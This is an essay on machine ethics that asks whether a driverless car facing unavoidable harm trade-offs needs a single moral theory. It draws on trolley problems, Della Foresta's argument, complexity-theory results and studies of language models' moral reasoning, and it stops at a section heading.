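# Can a machine that must choose whom to harm be given a single moral theory?

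## The problem and the two kinds of theory

Machine ethics is the study of how machines ought to act when their actions affect people, and of how engineers can build machines that act that way. It includes the study of harm trade-offs, which are choices in which every available action harms someone or puts someone at serious risk. Human drivers facing such a choice usually react before they can think about it, but a driverless car follows a program that people wrote or trained long before the emergency, with time to consider whom the car should endanger. Moral philosophers disagree about what those people should decide. The main division is between consequentialists, who judge an action only by how good its consequences are, and nonconsequentialists, who think that other things matter as well. Some writers hold that a machine with a second or two to act needs a single moral theory, because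 it has no time to weigh several.

The pavement example, an invented case, illustrates the disagreement. A driverless car with one passenger rounds a bend and comes upon three pedestrians in its lane. It cannot stop in time, and it has three possible manoeuvres.

| Option | Who is at risk | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | three pedestrians | 40% | 1.2 |
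| B: swerve onto the pavement | one bystander | 70% | 0.7 |
| C: swerve into a wall | the one passenger | 90% | 0.9 |

Each option endangers only the people listed in its row. The last column gives the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Death is the only harm in the example, so each pedestrian adds 0.4, for a total of 1.2. This is an average over many such crashes. If the three risks are independent, nobody dies under option A about 22% of the time, and all three pedestrians die about 6% of the time.

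The bystander is uninvolved, meaning that they took no part in creating the danger and are not at risk unless the car redirects the danger toward them. The pedestrians are already in the car's path, and the passenger chose to ride in it. Much of the disagreement between the theories is about whether any of these facts should affect the choice.

### Machines that may face such choices

Driverless trains already run in many cities, but a train cannot steer and has few choices. A rescue drone might have time to reach only one of two stranded groups. An autonomous weapon might have to weigh a strike against the risk to civilians nearby. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, describes the Metric of Evil, a computer model that the US Army funded to aid commanders and for eventual use in robots. The model adds up the evil of each consequence of a battlefield action, and its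 developers adjusted the weights until the results matched the judgement of an expert panel.

Even so, most of the literature is about cars, partly because a car cannot always avoid a crash. By Goodall's figures, a passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop, and a loaded lorry needs eight. Nobody can predict what every nearby driver, cyclist and child will do for that long. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a position from which every possible movement ends in a crash. Even a faultless car on a public road can only make such states less likely. Handing control back to a human takes too long, since Goodall estimates from highway design standards that a driver needs roughly 7 to 14 seconds to take in an unusual situation and respond.

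Americans drive 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, so even very rare situations should keep occurring. Goodall also points out that a driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room has already moved some risk from one person to another. On that view, the pavement example is an extreme case of how cars routinely shift risk between people.

Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, treats two deaths as turning points. In May 2016, a man died when his Tesla, running on "autopilot", hit a white truck, and in March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The Tesla's sensors had not detected the truck, so that crash involved no choice between victims. It is evidence that automated cars can kill, but not that they face harm trade-offs.

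### What each kind of theory counts

A normative theory is a general account of which actions are right and what makes them right. Consequentialists hold that whether an action is right depends only on how good its consequences are. In the pavement example, a consequentialist asks what is likely to happen to the five people under each option. It doesn't matter in itself that the bystander was minding their own business. It could matter indirectly, for instance if people who heard of such crashes became afraid to walk on pavements, because their fear would also be a consequence.

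This does not settle which option to choose, because a consequentialist also needs an account of which outcomes are better, and accounts differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* counts even an absurd theory on which the right act is the one that increases the number of goats in Texas as consequentialist. It separates classic utilitarianism, the best-known version, into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Two of these claims are that the values of the parts of an outcome add up, and that a benefit to one person counts as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. Someone who accepts both, and who counts only deaths, will compare the figures in the last column of the table. Consequentialists who give extra weight to people who are worse off could rank the same three options differently.

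Consequentialists also disagree about whether actual or expected results determine whether an act is right. Suppose the car swerves and kills the bystander when braking would, by luck, have spared everyone. The swerve was wrong judged by its actual results, even though it had the lowest expected number of deaths. A designer has only probabilities, so the expected version is more useful for programming a car.

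Nonconsequentialists hold that rights, intentions or who causes the harm can matter in themselves. They can still care about results, and most would think it worse for three people to die than for one. Deontology, the best-known branch, is a theory of duties and permissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) states that, on its familiar forms, some choices are forbidden however good their effects. The usual example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for the organs. If nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist who adds up lives seems bound to approve. Nearly everyone else is appalled, and some consequentialists revise their account of value to avoid that conclusion.

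Philosophers call this kind of moral bar a constraint. It forbids treating someone in a certain way even when doing so would produce a better outcome. Some deontologists take constraints to be absolute. Others, as McNaughton and Rawling explain in *Deontological ethics* (2011), think a constraint is always a strong moral reason but may be overridden when nothing else will prevent a catastrophe. In the pavement example, the obvious candidate is a constraint against killing an uninvolved person to save others, which would count against option B even though B has the lowest expected harm.

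### From the runaway tram to the driverless car

Much of the vocabulary for these arguments comes from an article about abortion, Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Edmonds recounts in *Thought experiment 10* (2025) that Foot, an Oxford philosopher, was asking whether a doctor might take the life of a foetus as a side effect of a procedure that saves the mother. The UK legalised abortion that same year, 1967. To find the principle involved, Foot compared two other cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a narrow track where five men are working to another where one man is working. In the other, rioters will kill five hostages unless the court executes someone for a crime, and the judge can satisfy them only by framing an innocent man. Both cases set one life against five, yet most people think the driver should steer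 towards the one man and are appalled at the idea that the judge might frame an innocent man.

Catholic moral theology offered an explanation, the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm an agent foresees as a side effect can be permissible even when the same harm, intended as a means, is not. The driver does not need the man on the second track to die. If the man finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives, the driver, in Foot's words, "does not then leap off and brain him with a crowbar". The judge's plan, by contrast, fails unless the innocent man dies.

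The doctrine does not excuse every side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists proportion among the traditional conditions, meaning that the good result must be important enough to make up for the bad one. A defender of the doctrine would notice that the bystander's death in option B does not help save the pedestrians, since they would be just as safe if the pavement were empty, and would then ask whether saving them is important enough to make up for that death.

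Foot had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive but now preferred to explain the cases by the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, or failing to prevent it. We have a negative duty not to injure people and a positive duty to help them, and Foot argued that the negative duty is generally stricter. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge, however, would be breaking a negative duty to one man in order to fulfil a positive duty to five. Foot added that a person can do harm without moving. An actor who fails to turn up, for example, spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it.

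Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, gave the trolley problem its name. In the 1976 wording that Lillehammer quotes in *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson asked why a driver called Edward may turn his trolley to save five people when David, a surgeon, may not cut up one healthy person to save five. Foot's answer covered both cases, but Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, then changed the driver's case so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by standing next to a switch can send the trolley onto the side track. The passer-by would kill a man by throwing the switch, but would only let five people die by doing nothing. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the passer-by may not throw the switch, yet Thomson thought that the passer-by plainly may.

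Thomson's own proposal was that the passer-by may turn the trolley because two conditions are met: doing so makes the existing threat to the five threaten one person instead, and the means used do not themselves infringe that person's rights. The surgeon does not meet the first condition. Someone who shoves a fat man off a footbridge to stop the trolley does not meet the second, because shoving people infringes their rights even when they come to no harm. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why redirecting an existing threat should have this special standing. In 2008 she changed her mind about the case, arguing that a passer-by who would not turn the trolley on themselves may not turn it on a stranger. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a paper about that change of mind, calls the problem "a thorn in the side of non-consequentialist moral theory" and concedes that no solution is uncontroversial.

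If a car that brakes in its lane is like the driver, it kills any pedestrian who dies. If it is more like the passer-by, it only fails to save them, and swerving is harder for a nonconsequentialist to justify.

Researchers began to build the field of machine ethics in the early 2000s, and some of its first products were programs that gave moral advice. One, called Jeremy, asked the user to estimate the intensity, duration and probability of an action's effects and multiplied the three numbers. The same team then wrote W.D., which drew on duties from the philosophers W. D. Ross and John Rawls. W.D. learned from test cases that scored how far an action met or violated each duty, and it was calibrated using expert judgement. So the field had both a consequentialist program and a deontological one almost from the start. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) brought the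 subject to a wider readership, and Nyholm lists it among the works that compared car crashes to the trolley problem.

Legal scholars were the first to study driverless cars seriously. Papers in philosophy and ethics journals followed from 2014, and Nyholm credits Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin with some of the earliest to explain why even very safe cars would need instructions for crashing. Lin imagined a car on a cliff road that meets a school bus in its lane and could save the children by driving over the edge. Nyholm gives two cases closer to the pavement example. In the first, a car carrying five passengers will hit a heavy obstacle unless it swerves onto a pavement and kills a pedestrian. In the second, the car carries one passenger and five pedestrians are on the pavement.

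Nyholm is wary of relying on such cases because trolley stories leave out most of what matters in traffic, set aside who is responsible for the emergency, and have certain outcomes, whereas a designer has to deal with risks. The pavement example includes probabilities, but this only partly answers the last objection, since a real car would have to estimate them from imperfect sensors. The example also doesn't specify whether the pedestrians had a right to be in the road.

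### Theories, decision rules and three answers

A car cannot run a normative theory, so it needs a decision rule, a procedure that returns an action for the situations it covers. The rule may draw on one theory, several or none. It often includes a cost function, a formula that gives each possible manoeuvre a number, and the car's planner searches for the manoeuvre with the lowest number.

Consequentialists have long distinguished their moral theory from the rules people should use to make decisions. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, the classic utilitarians, all denied that people should work out the consequences before every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball but golfers need not calculate forces while planning a shot. A consequentialist engineer might therefore give a car the plain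 rule "always brake in lane", reasoning that other road users can predict it and that swerving on bad sensor data would kill more people over the years. An engineer who believes in constraints might use a cost function and assign a very high penalty to steering at a bystander. We therefore can't infer either engineer's theory from the form of the code.

Rules also differ in how much they cover. "Always brake in lane" is complete, at least for a car whose brakes work, because it gives an action for every situation the car can meet. "Never steer at an uninvolved person" is incomplete because, in the pavement example, it rules out option B but leaves the car with no way to choose between the pedestrians and the passenger.

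Suppose, though, that three designers each have a rule that does give an answer here. The first minimises expected deaths, so the car swerves onto the pavement, where the figure is lowest, at 0.7. The second also minimises expected deaths but first excludes any option that redirects the danger onto an uninvolved person. That rules out the pavement and leaves braking, at 1.2, and the wall, at 0.9, so the car hits the wall. The third uses a rule called maximin, which picks the option where the worst-off person faces the least risk. That person's risk of death is 40% if the car brakes, 70% if it swerves onto the pavement and 90% if it hits the wall, so the car brakes. The designers already agree on every number in the table, so better sensors would not settle their disagreement.

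## Whether acting in time requires a single theory

One of the three designers' rules excludes the pavement and then minimises expected deaths. It mixes two kinds of theory, because it counts lives as a consequentialist would but also gives an uninvolved person special protection. In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) argues against such mixtures. He sees a need for one theory in a machine that has to act at once, because a theory whose duties can conflict will sometimes leave it without an answer.

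### The argument and the motorway case

Della Foresta writes mainly about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the general abilities of a person, but the worked example involves two driverless cars that are travelling fast on a crowded motorway and can exchange messages. Car A has five occupants, and car B, in the next lane, has one. A human-driven car suddenly speeds out of control onto the motorway and is about to hit car A, which has other traffic close in front and behind. Car A can take no evasive action (S0), or it can speed up or slow down sharply, risking a chain of further crashes (S1). The two cars can also act together, with car B driving itself off the road, sacrificing its occupant, so that car A can move into the empty lane (S2).

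| Decision | People affected | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| S0: car A takes no evasive action | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| S1: car A speeds up or slows down sharply | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| S2: car B leaves the road, car A takes its lane | 6 or more | 1 or more |

For whole numbers, "more than 5" and "6 or more" mean the same thing, so the options differ only in the last column. S2 does better there, and the two cars carry it out. Della Foresta admits that the example is simplified, since real cars would work with probabilities. He still takes it to show that under consequentialism there is "always an unambiguous right action" which a computer can work out.

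We can set out the argument for a single theory like this:

1. Some machines will have to act within seconds when every option may hurt someone and no human can take over.
2. A moral theory is supposed to guide action, so a theory that returns no action in such a situation has failed.
3. A theory with several duties returns no action when two equally weighty duties conflict.
4. A machine without an answer will stop, carry on as if nothing were wrong, or improvise. Stopping or carrying on could hurt many people, and improvising would make the machine unpredictable.
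5. Mixing several theories would require a further judgement about when each one applies, which would also make the machine less predictable.
6. So the machine needs one theory that returns an action every time.

Della Foresta then proposes consequentialism, arguing that it meets this requirement because it ranks outcomes by their value alone and has no separate duties that could conflict. The essay's main alternative is Powers's proposal to derive a machine's rules from Kant's categorical imperative, which tests whether everyone could act on the same maxim. Della Foresta finds this promising but rejects it because it provides no way to rank conflicting maxims.

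Much of this is hard to deny when the machine is a car. It can't hand control to a driver who, by Goodall's estimate, needs at least 7 seconds to take in the situation. And Della Foresta observes that if the program stops with an error at 50 km/h, how it handles errors becomes a moral matter.

The motorway case gives the conclusion less support than it seems to. Della Foresta also considers a version in which car B always protects its own occupant. Car B then stays where it is, car A has to choose between S0 and S1, and more than five people come to harm. But this happens because the two cars follow different rules. Any shared rule that required B to make way would prevent it, including one that a road authority had drawn up with no moral theory in mind.

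A second difficulty is that once car B refuses to move, the table has identical entries for S0 and S1, so car A's consequentialism does not pick out one action. Better estimates would probably break the tie, and designers could add an instruction such as "if two options score the same, slow down". But consequentialism itself permits either option in a tie, so even Della Foresta's preferred theory needs a small supplement from outside the theory to select exactly one action every time.

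### Four claims in one conclusion

The conclusion that a machine needs one theory that always returns an action combines four claims:

- The machine must output one action.
- Its rule must be complete, leaving no situation without an action.
- Its rule must be consistent, which means that it returns the same action whenever the relevant facts are the same.
- Its rule must come from one normative theory.

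The machine must output one action because a car can follow only one path, which is a fact about physics more than ethics. The strongest part of Della Foresta's argument is the case for completeness, because a gap in the rule leaves people's lives to whatever the software happens to do. Consistency, by which Della Foresta means predictability, matters because engineers need to test the car and other road users need to predict what it will do. These requirements don't establish where the rule has to come from.

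A rule based on a single principle can still fail to tell a machine what to do. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) turned several ethical principles into exact tests that a computer can apply to a plan. One was Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to cause harm or to allow harm it could have prevented. In the standard trolley case, pulling the lever kills one man, and doing nothing allows five preventable deaths. No plan passes the test, so a robot with only this principle would have no permitted action.

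A rule can also draw on more than one theory and still be complete and consistent, for example by giving duties weights. Suppose a designer counts the death of an uninvolved person twice. In the pavement example, the score for swerving onto the pavement rises from 0.7 to 1.4, braking stays at 1.2, and the car hits the wall, which has the lowest score at 0.9. The score depends on both the consequences and who suffers them, and the rule still gives an answer whenever the car can estimate the risks.

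Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, explains why this works in general. In the standard model of decisions under risk, the car assigns a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) to each possible state of the world and gives each outcome a score for its moral value. It then chooses the action for which the sum of credence times score is highest. The mathematics doesn't require the score to measure harm alone. An outcome can include whether the car killed a pedestrian or merely allowed the pedestrian to die, and the score can treat the two differently. A calculation that ends in a single number may therefore still draw on more than one moral theory.

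Designers can also rank their rules. For example, a rule could first exclude any option that puts someone at more than a 30% risk of death, and then minimise expected deaths among the rest. In the pavement example, the risks are 40%, 70% and 90%, so this excludes every option. The designer can make the rule complete by adding that the car should skip the exclusion when no option passes it. The car then swerves onto the pavement. Lindner and colleagues describe a related method from Dennis and others, which compares plans by their worst violation of a principle. A robot can then choose the plan whose worst violation is least serious, even if every plan violates something.

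A lottery could also settle the choice when the design team cannot agree whether the car should steer onto the pavement or into the wall. The car would draw a random number and act on the result. This rule is complete because it always gives the car an action, but two identical crashes could kill different people. Whether that makes the rule inconsistent depends on whether consistency requires the same outcome each time or only the same odds.

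A defender of Della Foresta could reply that a set of weighted duties is itself one theory. This is a reasonable use of the term, and Della Foresta does list the pluralism associated with W. D. Ross, which recognises several basic duties, among the normative theories. But if every rule that settles conflicts counts as one theory, then requiring one theory only means requiring a complete and consistent rule, which gives no reason to prefer consequentialism. If "one theory" means a theory with only one basic value, the requirement is substantive, but the need to settle conflicts no longer supports it, because weights and rankings settle them too. Della Foresta comes close to granting this by allowing that a machine's ethic may run into moral conflicts as long as it settles them predictably.

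Mixing theories does not require a fresh judgement in each case if the machine uses fixed weights or a fixed ranking, since these are as general as any other rule. Della Foresta connects mixing with particularism, the view that moral judgement cannot rely on general principles. That is a fair concern about a machine that decides on the spot which theory to consult.

Programmers have already built machines that use several moral theories. *Felix Lindner Publications* describes HERA, a software library for robots that implements utilitarianism, the doctrine of double effect and other principles side by side. A robot called IMMANUEL uses it to explain ethical decisions to people. Someone who put such software in a car would still have to choose a rule for combining the principles when they conflict, but that is a separate question from whether the car needs a single theory.

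### What fits into 1.4 seconds

The car may not have time to apply more than one theory. Suppose that in the pavement example it is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when its sensors detect the pedestrians 20 metres ahead. At a steady speed, it would reach them in about 1.4 seconds. If its planner produces a new path every 0.1 seconds, it can produce 14 paths in that time.

The road also has to be slippery. Davnall (2019) points out in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that a collision is inevitable in these cases only because the obstacle is within the car's stopping distance. On dry tarmac, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs only about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it would stop before reaching the pedestrians if it braked almost at once. On ice, where it might slow by only 2 metres per second every second, it would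 need about 48 metres. It would reach the pedestrians after 1.6 seconds, still moving at about 38 km/h.

Once the car has its estimates, applying the three designers' rules to three options takes a few dozen additions, multiplications and comparisons. Any modern processor can do that many thousands of times within a single planning cycle. Getting the estimates takes longer, because the car has to detect people and predict where they will move. Different theories need much of the same information. A car that minimises expected deaths has to estimate how likely the bystander is to die, and a car that protects uninvolved people has to detect that there is a bystander.

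Looking several steps ahead uses up the time. Suppose the car plans ten steps and can steer left, steer right or go straight at each one. That gives 3^10, or 59,049, possible plans. A computer that scores a million plans a second gets through them in 0.06 seconds, which is within one planning cycle. With twenty steps there are about 3.5 billion plans, and the same computer needs nearly an hour. Real planners avoid this by discarding most plans early.

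Suppose the designers want to score each of the ten-step plans under two theories. The number of scores doubles, from 59,049 to 118,098. Planning one step further ahead under a single theory would instead triple it, to 177,147. A second theory therefore adds fewer scores than an eleventh step, so a shortage of time is a better argument for a short planning horizon than for a single theory, except when a theory's tests themselves require a search.

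The designers don't have to decide as quickly as the car does. Davnall writes that they "have all the time in the world to decide what the car will value". They can compare theories for years, argue about how much weight to give an uninvolved person's death, test their rule on thousands of simulated crashes and then install the result. The car does not have to repeat their deliberation on the road. Whether having so much time changes what the designers are morally allowed to decide is a separate question.

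### What the studies of speed found

Storing the results of earlier deliberation can save a lot of work. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius (2022) tested three programs on simulated environments with ten situations. Each situation offered several actions, each with a value drawn at random between −40 and +40, which the programs could discover only by trying the action. One program tried every action and then always searched for the best one. Another settled for any action with a positive value. The third, a hybrid, began like the first, but after finding the best action for a situation it stored a rule of the form "if situation X, do action Y".

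Over 300 decisions, the program that settled for positive values was much faster than the exhaustive one, but its results were only satisfactory. The hybrid did as well as the exhaustive program with one twentieth of the resources, measured in computing steps. Stenseke and Balkenius call the hybrid's stored rules deontological, but also say that the program in effect represents a form of rule consequentialism. The rules contain only the results of earlier calculations about consequences, so the experiment shows that looking up an answer is faster than working it out, which would hold for any theory. The experiment also let the programs learn by carrying out bad actions, and nobody could let a car learn that way around pedestrians.

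*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), a preprint by Stenseke, considers the extreme case of stored rules, in which an agent has a suitable rule for every possible input. Such an agent could act in constant time, meaning that its response time would not grow with the size of the problem, but it would need a lot of memory to store the rules. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, a complete table needs about a million rows. With 60 such facts, it needs more than a billion billion. A car's designers therefore cannot list every crash in advance and have to rely on rules that each cover many cases.

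Stenseke's preprint also cites evidence that people make some moral judgements more slowly than others. In a 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues, a simultaneous second task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other judgements. This may partly explain why rules seem quick and calculation seems slow. The finding is about human attention, however, and a car's processor has different limits.

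More general results come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) introduces it with a salad bar. Suppose you give each ingredient a score and take everything above a certain level. You look at each ingredient once, so the work grows linearly, and twice as many ingredients means twice as much work. But ingredients that taste good separately can taste terrible together. To be sure of the best salad, you have to consider every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each additional ingredient. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion salads, and someone who could imagine one salad a second would need 34 years to consider them all.

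Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

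Lindner and colleagues studied how hard it is to determine whether a plan is morally permissible. Their deontological test checks whether any action in the plan is bad in itself. The computer goes through the list of actions once, so the work grows linearly with the number of actions. Their utilitarian test checks whether any other plan could have led to a better final state, so the computer has to search through everything the agent could have done. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

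The doctrine of double effect fell in between in difficulty. To find out whether a harm was a means to the agent's goal, the computer checks whether the goal would still have come about without that harm, and it may have to remove the harm from many different combinations of steps. For a test that forbids causing harm, it similarly checks whether the agent could have avoided the harm by skipping some part of the plan. A ten-step plan has 1,024 possible sets of steps to skip or keep. Both tests are co-NP-complete, so a "no" answer always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof that a plan is impermissible could be one set of steps that the agent should have left out, but finding that set may still take exponential time. This is the exception to the earlier point about computing time, since applying such a test by brute force to all 59,049 plans would take about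 60 million checks.

The deontological test is fast because people have already made the moral judgments. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that a car with little time to decide should follow a deontological theory, which is the opposite of Della Foresta's conclusion. In the model of the footbridge case, Lindner and colleagues gave pushing the man a value of −1, and in the lever case they gave pulling the lever a value of 0. The computer only reads these values. It cannot work out that pushing a man off a bridge is wrong, so someone has to label every action in advance.

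Checking a plan is also easier than finding one. A deontological robot still needs a plan that reaches its goal without any forbidden action, and planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete in general, with or without forbidden actions. Complexity classes describe the worst case as problems grow without limit, but a car that looks only ten steps ahead can compare all its plans under the utilitarian test, as the 0.06-second result showed.

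The results also depend on how a researcher defines each theory. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that consequentialism and deontology belong to equivalent complexity classes and that hedonism is easier than either. Stenseke and Balkenius report that consequentialism and deontology both need exponential time in the worst case in Reynolds's analysis. They contrast this with the linear and PSPACE-complete results from Lindner and colleagues, and conclude that the complexity of ethics remains poorly understood. They add that a real car's moral computation might be trivial compared with its sensing and training.

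In the 2024 paper, Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, are intractable. Consequentialists face too many possible plans and effects that are difficult to predict, while deontologists face the difficulties of general rules and the limits of logic. Virtue ethicists have to explain how a machine could learn good character. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". If that is right, moving to a single theory will not make a machine's moral problems tractable. Every theory needs shortcuts, and designers have to ask which ones do the least damage in the time available.

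*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) centres on this question. It describes moral reasoning by its breadth, which is how many people and relationships the reasoner keeps track of, and its depth, which is how many steps ahead the reasoner follows the consequences. Both draw on the same limited budget. In the paper's simplest model, reasoning uses αb + βbHᵖ of this budget, where b is breadth, H is depth, and α, β and p are constants. If p is 2 and the budget is large, a reasoner who keeps track of four times as many people and relationships can look only about half as far ahead.

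The paper illustrates the effect of looking further ahead with a network of five social media users: two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or sanction the connector as well. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better, at −0.088 against −0.297. Over ten steps, resentment has time to build up, and leaving the connector alone scores better, at −0.581 against −0.715. The moral values are the same in both cases. A car with a single theory could therefore be inconsistent, treating two identical emergencies differently because its processor was busier in one and could not look as far ahead.

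Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as efficient strategies for different demands. Utilitarianism suits large groups whose members affect each other only weakly, because it is a simple way to add up many people's interests. Deontological rules save effort by ruling out options before the agent evaluates them, though too many rules may leave no option. Contractualism, which requires that an action be justifiable to each person it affects, suits small groups and careful thought. For action in real time, they propose virtue ethics, which they model as a learned response with no looking ahead. On this view, a machine that meets different demands might do well to switch between strategies, and consequentialist calculation is not the best fit for the shortest deadlines.

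Kanwal and colleagues call their placement of the theories a caricature, and it is also not neutral between them. They assume that the true moral value of an action is the sum of everyone's welfare over time, so they treat a rule against killing only as a quicker way to approximate that sum. A deontologist would say that the rule is correct even for an agent with unlimited time. Someone who accepts the assumption has a good reason to let a machine use several strategies, but has already sided with consequentialists against deontologists about what makes an action right.

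### Whether such crashes are too rare to matter

Engineers and lawyers who work on driverless cars largely agree that the trolley problem is at best a distraction, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018). Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that many other design choices turn out to be far more important morally once we understand how these cars learn. Keeling reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that trolley-style dilemmas will rarely arise at speeds low enough for a car to make a meaningful choice, and that at higher speeds the car will rarely have enough control to choose.

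Davnall goes further and argues that a crash involving only one vehicle poses no dilemma, because the car should always brake in a straight line. Tyres have limited grip, and braking and turning both use it. A car that swerves therefore brakes less hard or starts to skid, so any collision happens at a higher speed or a worse angle. In one study that Davnall cites, a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h. The car also can't be sure what it is swerving towards. Its sensors may detect two people on the pavement and miss a third standing behind them, and any of the three might jump into the car's path.

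If Davnall is right, a real car could rarely know the figures in the pavement example well enough to act on them, and "always brake in lane" would be the best rule for such cases. This would not help the argument for a single theory, because the rule is complete and consistent, and a consequentialist and a deontologist could both accept it without resolving their disagreement. Davnall is much less confident about crashes with several vehicles, where an emergency stop is only a policy worth considering. Della Foresta's motorway case involves at least three cars, with more traffic close behind.

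Keeling replies that a case can be useful even if it never happens. No real gas fits the ideal gas law exactly, yet the law helps us understand real gases. Similarly, an invented crash can reveal which features of an action matter morally, and those features may also occur in ordinary driving. In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, but most people would presumably think it permissible for the car to brake instead. If so, avoiding harm is not the only thing that matters.

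This is a good defence of invented cases, but it doesn't restore the argument for a single theory. That argument relies on the danger of having no answer in an emergency. The rarer such emergencies are, the more sense it makes to handle them with a simple fallback such as braking and to focus on ordinary driving.

### Machines that learn

Another objection is that nobody writes moral theories into a modern driverless car. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that these cars depend on machine learning, at least for detecting what is around them. People give the computer examples of good and bad outputs, and it produces the steps that a person would write in a traditional program. They compare this to training a dog, which nobody can do by wiring its brain by hand.

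A car that learned to drive in this way may contain no instruction about expected deaths or uninvolved people, but it will still do something in a crash, even if its training included none. It can therefore have a complete rule without an explicit theory, although nothing guarantees that the rule is consistent or that anyone would approve of it.

The moral choices are instead made when the car is trained. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree about how many of the training examples should involve unavoidable crashes. One wants to leave them out, because the car will hardly ever face such crashes and too many examples could make it worse at ordinary driving. The other thinks the car must do the right thing in an unavoidable crash, however rare. Both want to save as many lives as possible. They might end up agreeing on a car that, in a few rare situations, steers into five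 people instead of one, because training it to do otherwise would cause more deaths elsewhere. A consequentialist who saw only one of those crashes would think the car had made a mistake, even though the programmers had used consequentialist reasoning to decide how to train it.

Language models are learned systems that can also give reasons, so researchers can test whether they keep to one theory. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) put the same dilemmas to eight models. In the standard trolley case, seven endorsed throwing the lever and one declined to choose. In the footbridge case, six rejected pushing the person, one declined to choose, and only Gemini endorsed it. So at least five of the eight accepted one death to save five in the first case and refused it in the second. Those models weren't applying a theory that only adds up lives, but they could still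 have been applying a single theory, because the double-effect test that Lindner and colleagues wrote gives the same pair of answers.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) examined models' stated reasons as well as their choices in more than 600 trolley problems, and sorted the reasons into consequentialist and deontological types. Advanced models gave more deontological reasons when a scenario was balanced and more consequentialist ones when it was imbalanced, and the paper concludes that language models do not simply adopt one moral perspective. This is better evidence of mixing, though a deontologist who allows constraints to be broken to prevent a catastrophe might reason similarly. A model's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its choice.

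A chatbot can decline to choose, as one model did in each of the two trolley cases. But if a car's planner returned no decision, the car would still be moving at 50 km/h, so its designers would need a fallback, such as braking in lane, whatever moral reasons the model tended to give.

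## Where the theories give different orders

Consequentialists and nonconsequentialists often agree on what a car should do. For example, both want it to stop if it can do so without hitting anyone. We can find where they differ by starting with a simple crash and changing one feature at a time. In the starting case, a car's brakes have failed, and it will kill five people in its lane unless it turns into a side road, where it will kill one. All six are adults, nobody has broken any rule, and every outcome is certain.

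The consequentialist in the table adds up harms and counts everyone equally. The last column gives a verdict that many nonconsequentialists would reach, but some of them would dispute every row.

| Case | What happens | Consequentialist | Nonconsequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | The car kills five in its lane or turns and kills one in a side road. | Turn, because one death is better than five. | Turn, because the car kills someone either way and should kill fewer. |
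| Pavement | The one person is on the pavement. | Turn, for the same reason. | Stay in lane, because the person is uninvolved and cars must keep off the pavement. |
| Barrier | The car cannot turn. It can signal a roadside barrier to swing out and knock one person into its path, and their body will stop it. | Swing the barrier, because one death is better than five. | Do not swing it, because that uses a person as a brake. |
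| Passenger | The one person is the car's passenger, who dies if it hits a wall. | Hit the wall, for the same reason. | Disputed. The passenger chose to ride in the car, but may also have a special claim to its protection. |
| Tanker | The lane holds a tanker instead of five people. Hitting it releases fumes that give 2,000 people a sore throat for a day. | Turn and kill the one person, if the sore throats add up to more than a death. | Stay in lane, because nobody's sore throat compares with a death. |
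| Careless five | The five ran into the road without looking. | Turn, unless this makes people more careless. | Stay in lane, because the one person should not pay for the others' mistake. |

### Whether the car is a driver or a bystander

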